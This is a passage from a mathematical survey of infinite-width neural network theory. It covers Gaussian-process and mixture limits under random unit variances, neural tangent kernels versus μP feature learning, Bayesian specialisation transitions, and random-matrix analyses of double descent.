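Lee and colleagues place the random variances on individual units. The weight from hidden unit j to output i is

V_ij = √λ_j G_ij,

where the G_ij are independent standard Gaussians and λ_j is the random variance of unit j. The λ_j are i.i.d., and their distribution may change with the width n. As n grows, the sum λ_1 + … + λ_n must converge in distribution to a finite random variable Λ. Equal variances λ_j = σ²/n give independent Gaussian weights, and Λ is then the constant σ².

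Every possible limit has the form

Λ = c + ξ_1 + ξ_2 + …

The constant c is the combined variance of countless units that are each negligible. The numbers ξ_1, ξ_2, … are the variances of individual units that stay important however wide the layer becomes. Without biases, the output's kernel splits in the same way:

K(x, x') = c E[φ(u)φ(v)] + ξ_1 φ(u_1)φ(v_1) + ξ_2 φ(u_2)φ(v_2) + …

Here u_k and v_k are the pre-activations of the k-th important unit at the two inputs. The first term is the fixed kernel of the usual limit, and the other terms are random.

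If no individual unit stays important as the width grows, the limit is an ordinary Gaussian process. Otherwise it is a mixture of Gaussian processes, in which one draws a random kernel and then a Gaussian process with that kernel. The outputs share the kernel, so they remain dependent on one another.

Which limit applies depends on how many units have a variance above a threshold x. The expected number is n P(λ_j > x). If it tends to zero for every x, no individual unit stays important in the limit.

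#### Four choices of variance

Lee and colleagues compare four distributions for λ_j in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. In the table, the input is scaled so that each hidden pre-activation has variance 1.

| Distribution of λ_j | Expected number of units with variance above 0.1, as n grows | Distribution of one output |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 2/n | 0 | Gaussian |
| Inverse gamma | 0 | Gaussian |
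| Bernoulli | 2 | Exactly zero in 37% of networks |
| Beta | 3.6 | Product of two independent Gaussians |
| Horseshoe | 6.3 | Cauchy |

In the inverse-gamma model, the variances are λ_j = Y_j/n, where Y_j has mean 2 and P(Y_j > y) is about 2/y² for large y. The expected number of units with λ_j > x is then about 2/(nx²), which goes to 0 as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the sum of the variances converges to 2. The limit is the same Gaussian process that Gaussian weights of variance 2/n would give, even though each weight has a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose kurtosis is infinite.

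In the Bernoulli model, λ_j is 1 with probability 2/n and 0 otherwise. In the infinite-width limit, the number of units that affect the output follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, so the network behaves like a tiny one with a random number of hidden units. About 14% of networks have no such units and output zero for every input.

In the beta model, the variances lie between 0 and 1 and average about 2/n. Infinitely many units contribute in the limit, but their contributions fall off exponentially when ranked from largest to smallest. Lowering the threshold for counting a unit's contribution by a factor of ten adds only about 2.3 units.

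The horseshoe model gives the weights of unit j the variance λ_j = (πU_j/n)², where n is the width and U_j is the absolute value of a Cauchy variable. As n grows, the expected number of units with λ_j above x tends to 2/√x, so some units can have very large variances, and the overall variance of the weights is infinite.

At a given input, each output of the horseshoe network has a Cauchy distribution, as in the network with independent Cauchy weights, but the joint distribution of the outputs is different. When one horseshoe output exceeds 10 in absolute value, a second output also does with a probability of about 59%, because the same few units feed both. For independent Cauchy outputs, the probability is about 6%.

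Lee and colleagues also simulated finite-width networks and measured the dependence between two outputs by the correlation between their squares. With inverse-gamma variances, this correlation fell from 0.11 at width 100 to 0.005 at width 2000. With beta variances, it stayed near 0.3.

#### Removing units

The Bernoulli, beta and horseshoe models all have c = 0, so all their variance comes from units that stay important. If we keep any fixed fraction of the units, choosing those with the largest variances, the share of the variance we lose therefore tends to zero as the width grows. With independent Gaussian weights or inverse-gamma variances, this share does not tend to zero. Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained MNIST networks. After they removed 95% of the units, accuracy was 98% with a horseshoe-based penalty and 24% with an equal-variance penalty.

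### Heavy tails are neither sufficient nor necessary

The inverse-gamma model shows that heavy-tailed weights need not change the limit. The limit is also unchanged whenever λ_j = Y_j/n and the Y_j have a fixed distribution with finite mean, because the law of large numbers then makes the sum constant in the limit. The group lasso prior, which researchers use to switch off whole units, also has a Gaussian process limit when suitably scaled.

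A new limit does not require power-law tails either. In the Bernoulli model, every nonzero weight is a standard Gaussian. The limit changes because the weight distribution changes with width. As the layer widens, the proportion of zeros grows, but a few weights keep their size. A histogram of the weights would show this, since their kurtosis is 3n/2, or 1500 for a layer of 1000 units.

The infinite-width limit can change even when a network's weights have an exactly Gaussian histogram. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the output weights of a network have variance 1/n or 4/n. The weights of any one network then look Gaussian, but across many networks each output follows a mixture of two Gaussians, and the outputs are dependent because they share the coin toss.

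The next table separates two of the properties that Gaussian weights lack in the infinite-width limit.

| Output weights | Single units stay important | Outputs stay dependent |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. with finite variance | No | No |
| I.i.d. with infinite variance | Yes | No |
| One random variance for the layer | No | Yes |
| Inverse-gamma variance for each unit | No | No |
| Bernoulli, beta or horseshoe variance for each unit | Yes | Yes |

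### How data change a random kernel

Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, derived the infinite-width posterior for Lee and colleagues' model when the observations have Gaussian noise. For any particular kernel, the usual Gaussian process formulas apply. The posterior averages their results over all the kernels the prior allows. If y is the list of observations of one output, K the matrix of kernel values at the data points and the noise variance 1/2, each kernel's prior probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to

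exp(−yᵀ(I + 2K)⁻¹y) / √det(I + 2K).

This factor is the probability of the data given the kernel, so the posterior favors kernels that make the data more probable. With several outputs the factors multiply, and every output affects the posterior over kernels. If the prior allows only one kernel, as with independent Gaussian weights, the data cannot change the kernel.

In the horseshoe network, observing one output can change the distribution of another at the same input. Before any data, the second output has a median size of 1. If the first output is 10, the median size of the second rises to 5.8, because the important units probably have large variances. The second output's distribution is still centred on zero, so the observation doesn't change its likely sign.

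Apollonio and colleagues' formula requires the matrix K to be invertible with probability 1. For the beta and horseshoe models, they guarantee this only when the inputs are linearly independent, so there can be no more data points than input variables. The Bernoulli model fails the condition because a kernel built from a few hidden units cannot have full rank when there are more data points than units. The posterior still converges in that case, but the formula does not describe its limit.

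For several inputs, Lee and colleagues' result assumes that the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first. Apollonio and colleagues proved that the order does not matter if the nonlinear function is continuous and bounded, or if only finitely many units stay important in every hidden layer after the first. Neither result covers several inputs when all the layers widen together.

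### Correlated weights within a filter

Correlations between Gaussian weights can also change the infinite-width limit. In convolutional networks, they change the kernel, but the limit is still a Gaussian process with independent outputs.

Sharing filters across positions lets a convolutional network recognise in one place a pattern it learned in another. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* that this sharing has no effect in the infinite-width limit if the filter weights are independent and the network has no pooling. Under these conditions, a network with a separate filter at every position gives exactly the same Gaussian process.

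The reason lies in which covariances the output uses. Let u_p and v_p be the pre-activations at position p for two different images. The next layer's covariance at position p is, apart from the bias, proportional to the sum over the filter's offsets δ of

E[φ(u_{p+δ})φ(v_{p+δ})].

Each term compares the two images at the same position. Terms that compare different positions would contain products of different filter weights, which average to zero. The final layer has separate weights for each position, so it also compares the images only at matching positions. Weight sharing creates covariances between different positions, but these do not enter the output.

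Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, restored the effect by letting the weights within a filter be correlated. If C_{δδ'} is the covariance between the weights at offsets δ and δ', the sum becomes

Σ C_{δδ'} E[φ(u_{p+δ})φ(v_{p+δ'})], taken over all pairs of offsets,

which includes comparisons between different positions.

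For example, take two rows of pixels, each dark except for one bright pixel, which is one step further right in the second row. Where a three-weight filter covers the bright pixel in both rows, it multiplies that pixel by one weight in the first row and by a neighbouring weight in the second. If the weights are independent, the two pre-activations are uncorrelated, and in a network with one tanh layer and no biases, so are the outputs for the two rows. If the three weights in each filter are always equal, the filter responds identically to both rows at two of the three positions that each bright pixel affects, and the correlation between the outputs is 2/3.

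If the weights within each filter are perfectly correlated, the filter takes a local average (mean pooling), which discards fine detail. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk got their best results with partly correlated weights. Fortuin and colleagues also found correlations between neighbouring weights in trained filters.

### Weights correlated across layers

Weights can also be correlated between layers. Researchers have studied this mainly in residual networks, where each layer adds an update to its input:

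h_{l+1} = h_l + β A_l φ(B_l h_l).

A_l and B_l are weight matrices, and β controls the size of each update. The limit here takes the number of layers L to infinity at fixed width.

The right value of β depends on how fast the updates accumulate. If the weight at one position of A_l has variance 1 in every layer, its sum over 1000 layers has a typical size of about √1000 ≈ 32 when the layers are independent, about 1000 when they all have the same weights, and about 280 when the correlation between layers k apart is 1/√(1 + k). β should therefore shrink as L^(−1/2) for independent layers and as L^(−1) for identical layers. In the correlated example, using L^(−1/2) would make the accumulated updates about nine times too large at 1000 layers, and the excess would keep growing with depth.

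Marion and colleagues had conjectured from experiments that correlated weights fall between these two cases. Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026) proved a general version in *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*. If the entries of A_l are Gaussian and the correlation between layers k apart falls off as k^(−r), with r between 0 and 1, the critical scaling is roughly L^(−H), where H = 1 − r/2. The signal then follows a differential equation driven by fractional Brownian motion, a random path whose successive movements are positively correlated. With independent layers, ordinary Brownian motion drives the equation instead.

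The shape of the weight distribution also matters more when the layers are correlated. With independent layers, a broad class of finite-variance distributions leads to the same Brownian limit. Benning and colleagues show that this universality fails for long-range correlations. If each weight is ξ² − 1, where ξ comes from a correlated Gaussian sequence, the correlation between weights k layers apart falls off as k^(−2r). When r is below 1/2, the critical scaling becomes L^(−(1 − r)), and the path that drives the equation is no longer Gaussian.

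The theorem applies to networks at initialisation. It requires a smooth, bounded nonlinear function such as tanh. The matrices B_l must also approach a continuous path as the number of layers grows, so they cannot be drawn independently in each layer.

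## What happens to the infinite-width results when the network learns

The Gaussian process limit requires each weight matrix to be independent of the signals that pass through it. Training breaks this independence because every update depends on those signals. In a very wide network, the way the output and the learning rate scale with width determines whether this dependence still matters. In a Bayesian network, the amount of data per unit or per weight determines whether it matters.

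### Two ways to learn the same number

A network with one input, n linear hidden units and one output is simple enough to work out by hand. Hidden unit j has an incoming weight u_j and an outgoing weight v_j, all independent standard Gaussians before training. The network is trained to output 1 for the input 1 with one step of gradient descent on the loss (f − 1)²/2, where f is its output.

Suppose the output is

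f = (u_1v_1 + … + u_nv_n)/√n,

as in the Gaussian process limit. It starts as a random number of typical size 1. With a learning rate of 1/2, the step changes u_j by (1 − f)v_j/(2√n) and v_j by (1 − f)u_j/(2√n). All these changes push the output the same way, and together they move it by almost exactly 1 − f, so it becomes 1. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight has moved by only about 0.5% of its size.

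The second network divides the sum by n instead of √n and uses a learning rate n times as large. Its output starts near 0. The same step changes u_j by v_j/2 and v_j by u_j/2, and the output again becomes 1. This time the variance of the weights rises from 1 to 1.25, and the correlation between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights rises from 0 to 0.8. In the first network, a correlation of 0.01 was enough to bring the output to 1.

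In both networks, the histogram of each layer is still Gaussian after the step. The networks have learned the same thing, but only the second has changed its hidden units by an amount that does not shrink with width. Theorists call this kind of change feature learning.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the first kind of learning for deep networks. Their kernel measures how far a change to the weights that affects the output at one input also affects the output at another:

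Θ(x, x') = the sum over all weights θ_p of (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x')/∂θ_p).

If gradient descent takes very small steps on the squared error over m examples, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/m)[Θ(x, x_1)(f(x_1) − y_1) + … + Θ(x, x_m)(f(x_m) − y_m)].

This equation holds for any network, but Θ generally depends on the weights and changes as they do. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit Θ is deterministic at initialisation and constant throughout training. The equation is then linear, and its solution is kernel regression with Θ.

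The kernel follows a recursion like that of the Gaussian process kernel K. For weights of variance 1/n,

Θ^(l+1) = K^(l+1) + Θ^(l) E[φ'(u)φ'(v)], with Θ^(1) = K^(1),

where u and v are Gaussian with the covariances given by K^(l), and φ' is the slope of the nonlinear function. The first term comes from training the last layer and the second from training the layers below it. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases, and two perpendicular inputs of equal length. The Gaussian process kernel gives their outputs a correlation of 0.32. In the tangent kernel, training the hidden layer adds to the value for identical inputs but nothing to the value for perpendicular ones, so the ratio is half as large, 0.16.

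As in the Gaussian process limit, the Gaussian shape of the weights matters only in the first layer.

#### Why the features stay fixed

Jacot and colleagues show that, as the width n grows, the largest singular value of the change in a weight matrix shrinks to zero relative to that of the initial matrix. Each hidden unit's pre-activation also changes by order 1/√n, so the pre-activations stay Gaussian during training, with their initial covariance. A Gaussian histogram of trained weights is uninformative in this regime, because the weights are nearly the same random numbers drawn at initialisation.

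The output can change by an amount of order 1 even though each hidden unit barely changes. Each of the n hidden units changes by about 1/√n and is multiplied by an output weight of about 1/√n, so it changes the output by about 1/n. Because the changes in the hidden units align with the output weights, these n contributions add up instead of cancelling. The similarity between two inputs, as the hidden layer represents them, is an average over units rather than a sum, so it changes only by about 1/√n.

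This is a problem for transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and reuse its hidden layers for another. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, point out that the reused layers are no better than random ones in the kernel limit. In their experiment with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors, the tangent kernel left American cities and states mixed, while feature-learning networks separated them.

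#### Finite networks

Jacot and colleagues compared networks of different widths with the infinite-width limit. In four-layer networks, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps at a width of 500 but hardly changed at 10,000. The distribution of trained outputs was close to the predicted Gaussian even at a width of 50, although that test used only four training points on a circle.

The theory splits a network's error into components that shrink as exp(−λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of the kernel on the training data. In a test on 512 MNIST digits, the largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and the next was 0.00108, so the second component takes about 42 times longer to learn. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

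The theorem holds for a fixed training time as the widths grow one layer at a time, so it does not describe a network of fixed width as training time increases.

### A scaling that lets features change

Yang and Hu studied the ways of scaling the initial weights and the learning rate with width that keep the signals finite and let the output change during training. For tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, they proved that under every such scaling, either the hidden features change by an amount that does not vanish as width grows, or the network follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The result covers stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

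The usual initialisation, with weight variance 1/n, belongs to the kernel class. Consider one hidden matrix W, with incoming signals x_j of typical size 1 and derivatives g_i of the output with respect to its pre-activations. A gradient step changes W_ij by

−η × (loss derivative) × g_i x_j.

The output weights have size 1/√n, so g_i does too. The step changes the output by about η(g_1² + … + g_n²)(x_1² + … + x_n²), which is of order ηn. To keep this change finite as n grows, η must shrink like 1/n, and each pre-activation then changes by only about 1/√n.

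Yang and Hu's Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) instead starts the output weights at size 1/n. Then g_i is of order 1/n, the learning rate can stay constant as n grows, and every pre-activation changes by order 1. They also rescale the first layer so that it learns at a comparable rate. In a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, the largest workable learning rate fell as 1/n under the standard scaling and stayed constant under μP, as the theory predicts.

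This scaling removes the Gaussian process limit. With output weights of size 1/n and random signs, the initial output is of order 1/√n and vanishes in the limit. Yang and Hu prove that the initial output vanishes in every feature-learning limit of their class. The trained function also becomes deterministic, so a wide network no longer behaves like a random function that can be conditioned on data.

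#### Small entries, large effect

The table compares the two scalings for a hidden matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, with all constants of order 1 set to 1.

| | Initial matrix | Update, kernel scaling | Update, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Sum of squared entries | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Largest singular value | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Contribution to a pre-activation | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

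Under μP, the update changes a typical weight by 1% and the variance of the weights by 0.01%, too little to show in a histogram. But the update's largest singular value is comparable to that of the initial matrix, because all the update's entries follow one pattern that matches the incoming signal. The rank-one addition in the shuffling example, which moved each weight by 0.003 in a matrix of width 1000, is an update of this kind.

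Later steps add further patterns, but the update remains concentrated. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) compares two measures of the update's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries and its largest singular value. The ratio of the first to the second stays bounded as the width grows, whereas for a square random matrix it is about √n/2, or 50 at this width, and grows without limit. The result covers simple networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and optimisers such as Adam. Random matrix theory addresses how such an update changes the full spectrum.

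The same contrast between independent and aligned contributions applies to depth. In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied residual networks with L blocks. At initialisation, each block contributes about 1/√L to the signal, and the contributions are independent, so they add up to about 1. Each block's update contributes only about 1/L, but the updates point the same way, so they also add up to about 1. This scaling works well when each block has one weight matrix. When blocks have two or more, as in transformers, Yang and colleagues found that every scaling of this type has a defect in the limit of infinite depth.

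### Separating fresh noise from learned correlation

A theory of feature learning has to handle a weight matrix that is no longer independent of its inputs. The trained matrix is the initial matrix W plus the sum of its updates. After a fixed number of steps, the updates consist of a small number of patterns that the theory can track explicitly. W itself is harder to handle because it now multiplies signals that depend on it. Gradient descent multiplies by the transpose Wᵀ in the backward pass, and later forward passes multiply the resulting signals by W.

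Suppose the incoming signal is x = Wᵀy, where y is a fixed list of n numbers of typical size 1 and W has independent entries of variance 1/n. Then entry i of Wx is

y_i (W_i1² + … + W_in²) + the sum over k ≠ i of y_k (W_i1W_k1 + … + W_inW_kn).

The first bracket is close to 1 by the law of large numbers. The remaining sum is close to a Gaussian whose variance is the average of y_k². If a new random matrix, independent of W, multiplied the same x, the result would be Gaussian noise with exactly this variance. So

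Wx ≈ fresh Gaussian noise + y.

Yang and Hu's method, Tensor Programs, applies this kind of bookkeeping to the whole training process. Each time W or its transpose multiplies a signal, the method splits the result into a part that behaves like the output of a fresh random matrix and a correction from earlier uses of W. This lets it track the distribution of hidden-unit values at every step, even when the trained weights are neither Gaussian nor independent. It assumes isotropic Gaussian weights only at initialization.

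In the example, only the variance of the initial weights matters, so entries of +1/√n or −1/√n would give the same result. The first and last layers are different. In a network with one hidden layer, the output under μP is an average over units of a quantity that depends on u_j and v_j individually:

f(x) = the average over j of v_j φ(u_j x).

The shape of the initial weight distribution can affect the trained function because no sum over many weights averages it out. With linear units, only the variances and the covariance matter, as in the opening example, but with nonlinear units the trained function generally depends on the whole initial distribution of both layers' weights. In the Gaussian process limit, by contrast, the shape of the output weights' distribution has no effect.

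### Bayesian networks whose width grows with the data

The Bayesian version of these questions is also connected to training. Ringel and colleagues describe gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, whose long-run distribution over weights is proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T sets the noise strength. If the loss includes weight decay, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior.

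For a fixed data set, the posterior of an infinitely wide network is that of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Real networks have finite width and are often trained on more examples than they have units in a layer, so theorists let the number of examples P grow in proportion to the width n.

#### Rescaling the kernel

Li and Sompolinsky analysed this limit in 2021 for deep networks with linear units. The case of one hidden layer is short enough to derive here. Let

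f(x) = (v_1h_1(x) + … + v_nh_n(x))/√n,

where each h_j is a linear function of the input with standard Gaussian weights, scaled so that its kernel is K. For any fixed output weights, f is exactly a Gaussian process with kernel SK, where S is the average of v_j². Under the prior, S is close to 1, and its log-density is roughly (n/2)(log S − S). The data multiply this density by the probability of the observed values given S. For noise-free values y, the logarithm of that factor is

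−(P/2) log S − Pr/(2S), with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P.

The number r is about 1 if the observed values are as large as the prior expects. (The argument needs P to be no larger than the number of inputs, so that K has an inverse.) Maximising the total gives

S = 1 + (P/n)(r/S − 1).

If P is much smaller than n, then S stays near 1 and the Gaussian process result holds. For example, if the observed values are twice as large as expected, then r = 4, and the scale S is 1.03 when P = n/100, 2 when P = n, and 3.26 when P = 10n.

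The data can change the kernel's scale but not which inputs are similar under the kernel. In the noise-free case, S cancels from the mean prediction and affects only its uncertainty. With noisy data, S also changes how strongly the model smooths the data. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, summarise several such results by saying that the network becomes equivalent to an optimally regularised kernel method. They suggest that the fully connected architecture may explain why the network learns so little, since convolutional networks learn more informative features in the same limit.

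The formula also depends on the output weights being Gaussian. If every v_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, S is always 1 and the data cannot rescale the kernel, whatever the ratio P/n. The Gaussian and ±1 priors have the same variance and the same infinite-width limit for a fixed data set. Their results differ when the number of data points grows with the width, because the probability of an unusual S depends on the whole distribution of the v_j.

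#### Posterior weights that are not Gaussian

A Bayesian network can learn features if the prior makes its output small, as μP does at initialisation. Let

f(x) = the average over n units of v_j φ(u_j x),

with standard Gaussian priors on all weights, and condition on f(1) = 1. As n grows, the posterior density of a unit's two weights approaches

exp(−u²/2 − v²/2 + t v φ(u)), up to a constant,

where the number t takes the value that makes the average of vφ(u) equal to 1. For linear units, t is about 0.62. Each weight is then still Gaussian, with variance 1.62, but the two weights of a unit have a correlation of 0.62.

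For ReLU units, t is about 0.74 and the posterior over the incoming weights is no longer Gaussian but skewed. About 60% of the weights are positive and follow half of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.5, while the negative ones follow half of a Gaussian with the prior's standard deviation of 1. A histogram of the weights would show this skew at any width, unlike the changes in the kernel regime.

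Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) analysed Bayesian networks with small output weights on classification tasks. They found that the form of the learned representation depends on the activation function. With linear units, every unit carries a graded signal for the classes. Sigmoid-like units fall into groups whose members respond in the same way, and in ReLU networks a few units represent each class.

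### When there are as many examples as weights

In these theories, feature learning is strongest when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights rather than the number of units. Barbier and colleagues studied this case with a network of d inputs and k hidden units, where k is proportional to d and the number of examples is αd². They used a "teacher" network with random weights to label random Gaussian inputs, with some noise. A "student" network of the same form then learned from these examples by Bayesian inference, using the correct prior and noise level. Because the student's assumptions are all true, no other method can have a lower average error.

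The nonlinear function can be written as a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. This splits the teacher's function into terms that differ greatly in how much data they need:

- The linear term depends on d numbers, which the student learns perfectly from order d² examples.
- The quadratic term depends on a d by d matrix, the sum over hidden units of v_i w_i w_iᵀ, where w_i is the list of weights entering unit i. The student learns this matrix gradually as α grows.
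- The cubic and higher terms depend on arrays with d³ or more entries, far too many for the student to learn one by one.

#### The universal phase

With relatively few examples, the student learns only the linear and quadratic terms, and the higher-order terms act like extra noise. Each of the student's hidden units has only a slight similarity, of order 1/√k, to every hidden unit of the teacher, so the student does not identify any of them.

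In this phase the error depends on the prior over the hidden weights only through its variance. Each entry of the quadratic term's matrix sums contributions from many hidden units, which hides the shape of the individual weights' distribution. Weights of +1 or −1 therefore give the same error as Gaussian weights of the same variance. The distribution of the output weights v_i still matters, because they appear directly in the matrix.

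#### The specialisation transition

Above a critical value of α, identifying the teacher's individual hidden units becomes the better strategy, which Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. There are only kd hidden weights, so order d² examples contain enough information to estimate them, and estimating them gives all the higher terms at once. The transition to specialisation is discontinuous. Above it, the error falls faster as α increases and depends on the full prior.

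Whether specialisation occurs depends on both the activation function and the prior on the weights. With a purely quadratic activation and equal output weights, the output depends on the hidden weight matrix W only through WᵀW. Rotating the hidden units into one another changes neither WᵀW nor an isotropic Gaussian prior, so the student cannot identify the teacher's individual units and specialisation never happens. If the prior instead restricts each weight to +1 or −1, most rotations produce weights outside those values, and specialisation is possible. For activations with higher-order parts, such as ReLU, specialisation can occur even with Gaussian weights, because rotating the hidden units generally changes the output.

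For ReLU with Gaussian weights, k = d/2 and noise variance 0.1, the theory predicts the transition at α ≈ 5.54. The student therefore needs about 11 examples per hidden weight before it benefits from knowing the shape of the prior.

#### How well the theory matches simulations

The theory uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and assumes that the student's and teacher's outputs are jointly Gaussian over random inputs. Barbier and colleagues tested it by sampling the student's weights for networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. For binary weights and three polynomial functions, the measured errors agreed closely with the predictions in both phases. They also agreed well for ReLU with Gaussian weights, apart from small deviations at some values of α near the transition.

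However, the samplers reached the specialised solution only with help. In most of these tests they started near the teacher's weights, which no one would know in practice. When Barbier and colleagues started the samplers or the Adam algorithm from random weights, they either stayed at the universal solution or needed a time that appeared to grow exponentially with d. For continuously distributed output weights, the evidence for this difficulty was inconclusive. A practical algorithm may therefore keep making predictions that depend only on the prior's variance, even where an ideal Bayesian learner would use the prior's shape.

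#### Deeper networks

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) improved the theory and extended it to several hidden layers. Hidden units with larger output weights specialise first, so the transition can split into a sequence of transitions. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can specialise before the second, and learning from a deeper teacher takes more data. For more than two hidden layers, the results require a nonlinear function without linear or quadratic parts, which excludes the usual choices.

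Barbier and colleagues also tested the Gaussian assumption about the outputs on a ReLU network with 300 inputs. The moment generating function of the outputs' joint distribution differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average. They conjecture that the theory is exact for one hidden layer when the activation function has no quadratic part. When it has one, the numerical solution can fail. For a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, an earlier rigorous result agrees with the universal solution, but the new equations seem to favour specialisation when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. Numerical error may be responsible, because the two solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that decides between them.

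### Which predictions hold in which regime

For fully connected networks, the next table lists what learning changes in each limit and where the shape of the initial or prior weight distribution matters beyond its mean and variance.

| Setting | What the data change | Layers whose weight shape matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, kernel scaling | The output, but not the hidden features | First |
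| Gradient descent, μP | The output and the hidden features | First and last |
| Bayesian, fixed data set | The output, with a fixed kernel | First |
| Bayesian, examples proportional to width | Also the kernel's scale | First and last |
| Bayesian, examples proportional to weights, universal phase | Linear and quadratic terms | Last |
| Bayesian, examples proportional to weights, after specialisation | Individual hidden units | All |

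The first layer is missing from the fifth row because the number of inputs also grows in that case, so each first-layer pre-activation sums over many weights.

Measurements indicate that trained language models are outside the kernel regime. In Pythia, Staats and colleagues found that the largest singular directions came to match the inputs during training, and the feed-forward weights that Ding examined ended far from their initial direction. By contrast, μP predicts that at a width of 10,000 the weight vector of a matrix moves by only about 1% of its length, which barely changes its direction. The μP theorems do not describe the final weights of such models either, because they cover a fixed number of steps and long training with weight decay can erase much of the initial matrix.

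The last two rows seem to be the closest Bayesian comparison to large language models. Barbier and colleagues note that developers of these models scale the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of weights. But text is not the output of a teacher network, and language models are not trained by Bayesian inference with a correct prior, so we can't directly infer from these rows whether language models have such a transition or where it would occur.

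## Random-matrix results for random weights and for trained ones

The Gaussian process and tangent-kernel limits describe networks much wider than the number of training examples. Random matrix theory can also describe networks whose width is comparable to that number. Its most complete results are for networks in which only the last layer is trained.

### The random-features model

A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights W stay at their random initial values. Training changes only the output weights a_j in

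f(x) = a_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + a_n φ(w_n·x),

where w_j is the list of d weights entering unit j. Let Φ be the matrix of hidden values, with a row for each of the n units and a column for each of the m training examples. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus γ(a_1² + … + a_n²), and its solution is

a = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + mγI)⁻¹y,

where y lists the m target values. The inverse makes the spectrum of Φ matter, because a small eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ produces large output weights when γ is small.

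For fixed inputs, the rows of Φ are i.i.d. because the weights are. Averaged over the weights, the product of a unit's values at inputs x and x' is the kernel K(x, x') = E[φ(w·x)φ(w·x')], as in the Gaussian process limit. If n is much larger than m, ΦᵀΦ/n is close to the matrix K of kernel values at the training inputs. If n and m are comparable, each entry is still close to its kernel value, but the m² small errors together change the spectrum.

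Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, review a method for this case. It replaces the random inverse by a fixed matrix that gives the same errors in the limit:

(ΦᵀΦ/m + γI)⁻¹ ≈ ((n/m)K/(1 + δ) + γI)⁻¹.

The number δ is the trace of K times the right-hand side, divided by m. For n > m and γ close to zero, this gives δ = (m/n)(1 + δ), so 1 + δ = n/(n − m) and the correction to the kernel depends only on n and m.

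### The peak in test error

With γ close to zero and n > m, Liao and Mahoney's formula for the test error simplifies to

test error ≈ (error of kernel regression with K) + s² yᵀK⁻¹y/(n − m).

A hidden unit's values at the training inputs partly predict its value at a new input, and s² is the average variance of the part they don't predict. The output weights multiply these unpredicted parts, and the squared output weights sum to about yᵀK⁻¹y/(n − m), where n is the number of hidden units and m is the number of training examples. With 1000 examples, widening the network from 1100 to 2000 units therefore cuts the second term by a factor of ten.

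The term diverges at n = m, where the network is just wide enough to fit every example, because Φ is then square and its smallest singular values are close to zero. The error falls again as the network gets wider still, a pattern known as double descent. Mei and Montanari derived the precise test error of this model for random inputs.

Ordinary linear regression has the same peak. With 512 inputs, true coefficients of length 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, Liao and Mahoney's formula gives an error of 0.6 for 256 examples, 0.9 for 569 and 0.1 for 1024 when there is almost no ridge penalty. Adding data can therefore make predictions worse near the peak. A larger penalty flattens the peak considerably.

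The peak's location is the same for every invertible K, so changing the weight distribution does not move it. The theorem allows any i.i.d. first-layer weights with mean zero, a fixed variance and tails at least as light as a Gaussian's. Laplace weights have heavier tails, so the theorem does not cover them, but the result plausibly still holds because their variance is finite.

The error can still depend on the shape of the weight distribution, because K depends on it unless each w·x is a sum of many terms of similar size.

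### Gaussian equivalence

For random inputs and d comparable to m, the nonlinear features behave like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. Theorists call this Gaussian equivalence. Let the components of x be independent standard Gaussians and the weights have variance 1/d, so that each pre-activation z is approximately a standard Gaussian. Split the nonlinear function into

φ(z) = μ_0 + μ_1 z + (a remainder uncorrelated with z),

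where μ_0 = E[φ(z)], μ_1 = E[zφ(z)] and the remainder has variance μ_2². The equivalent feature for unit j is

μ_0 + μ_1 w_j·x + μ_2 × (independent standard Gaussian noise).

For ReLU, μ_0 = 0.40, μ_1 = 0.5 and μ_2 = 0.30.

The reason lies in the kernel. For jointly Gaussian pre-activations with correlation ρ, the average product of features is a power series,

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = c_0² + c_1²ρ + c_2²ρ² + c_3²ρ³ + …,

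where c_0 = μ_0, c_1 = μ_1, and the squares of the later coefficients add up to μ_2². For two different random inputs, ρ is about 1/√d. With d = m = 10,000 it is typically 0.01, and ρ² is about 0.0001. The matrix of all the values of ρ has eigenvalues up to 4, whereas the variation in ρ² forms a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is only about 0.03. Apart from a constant, the higher powers therefore matter only on the diagonal, where ρ = 1. There they add μ_2² to each entry, just as independent noise would.

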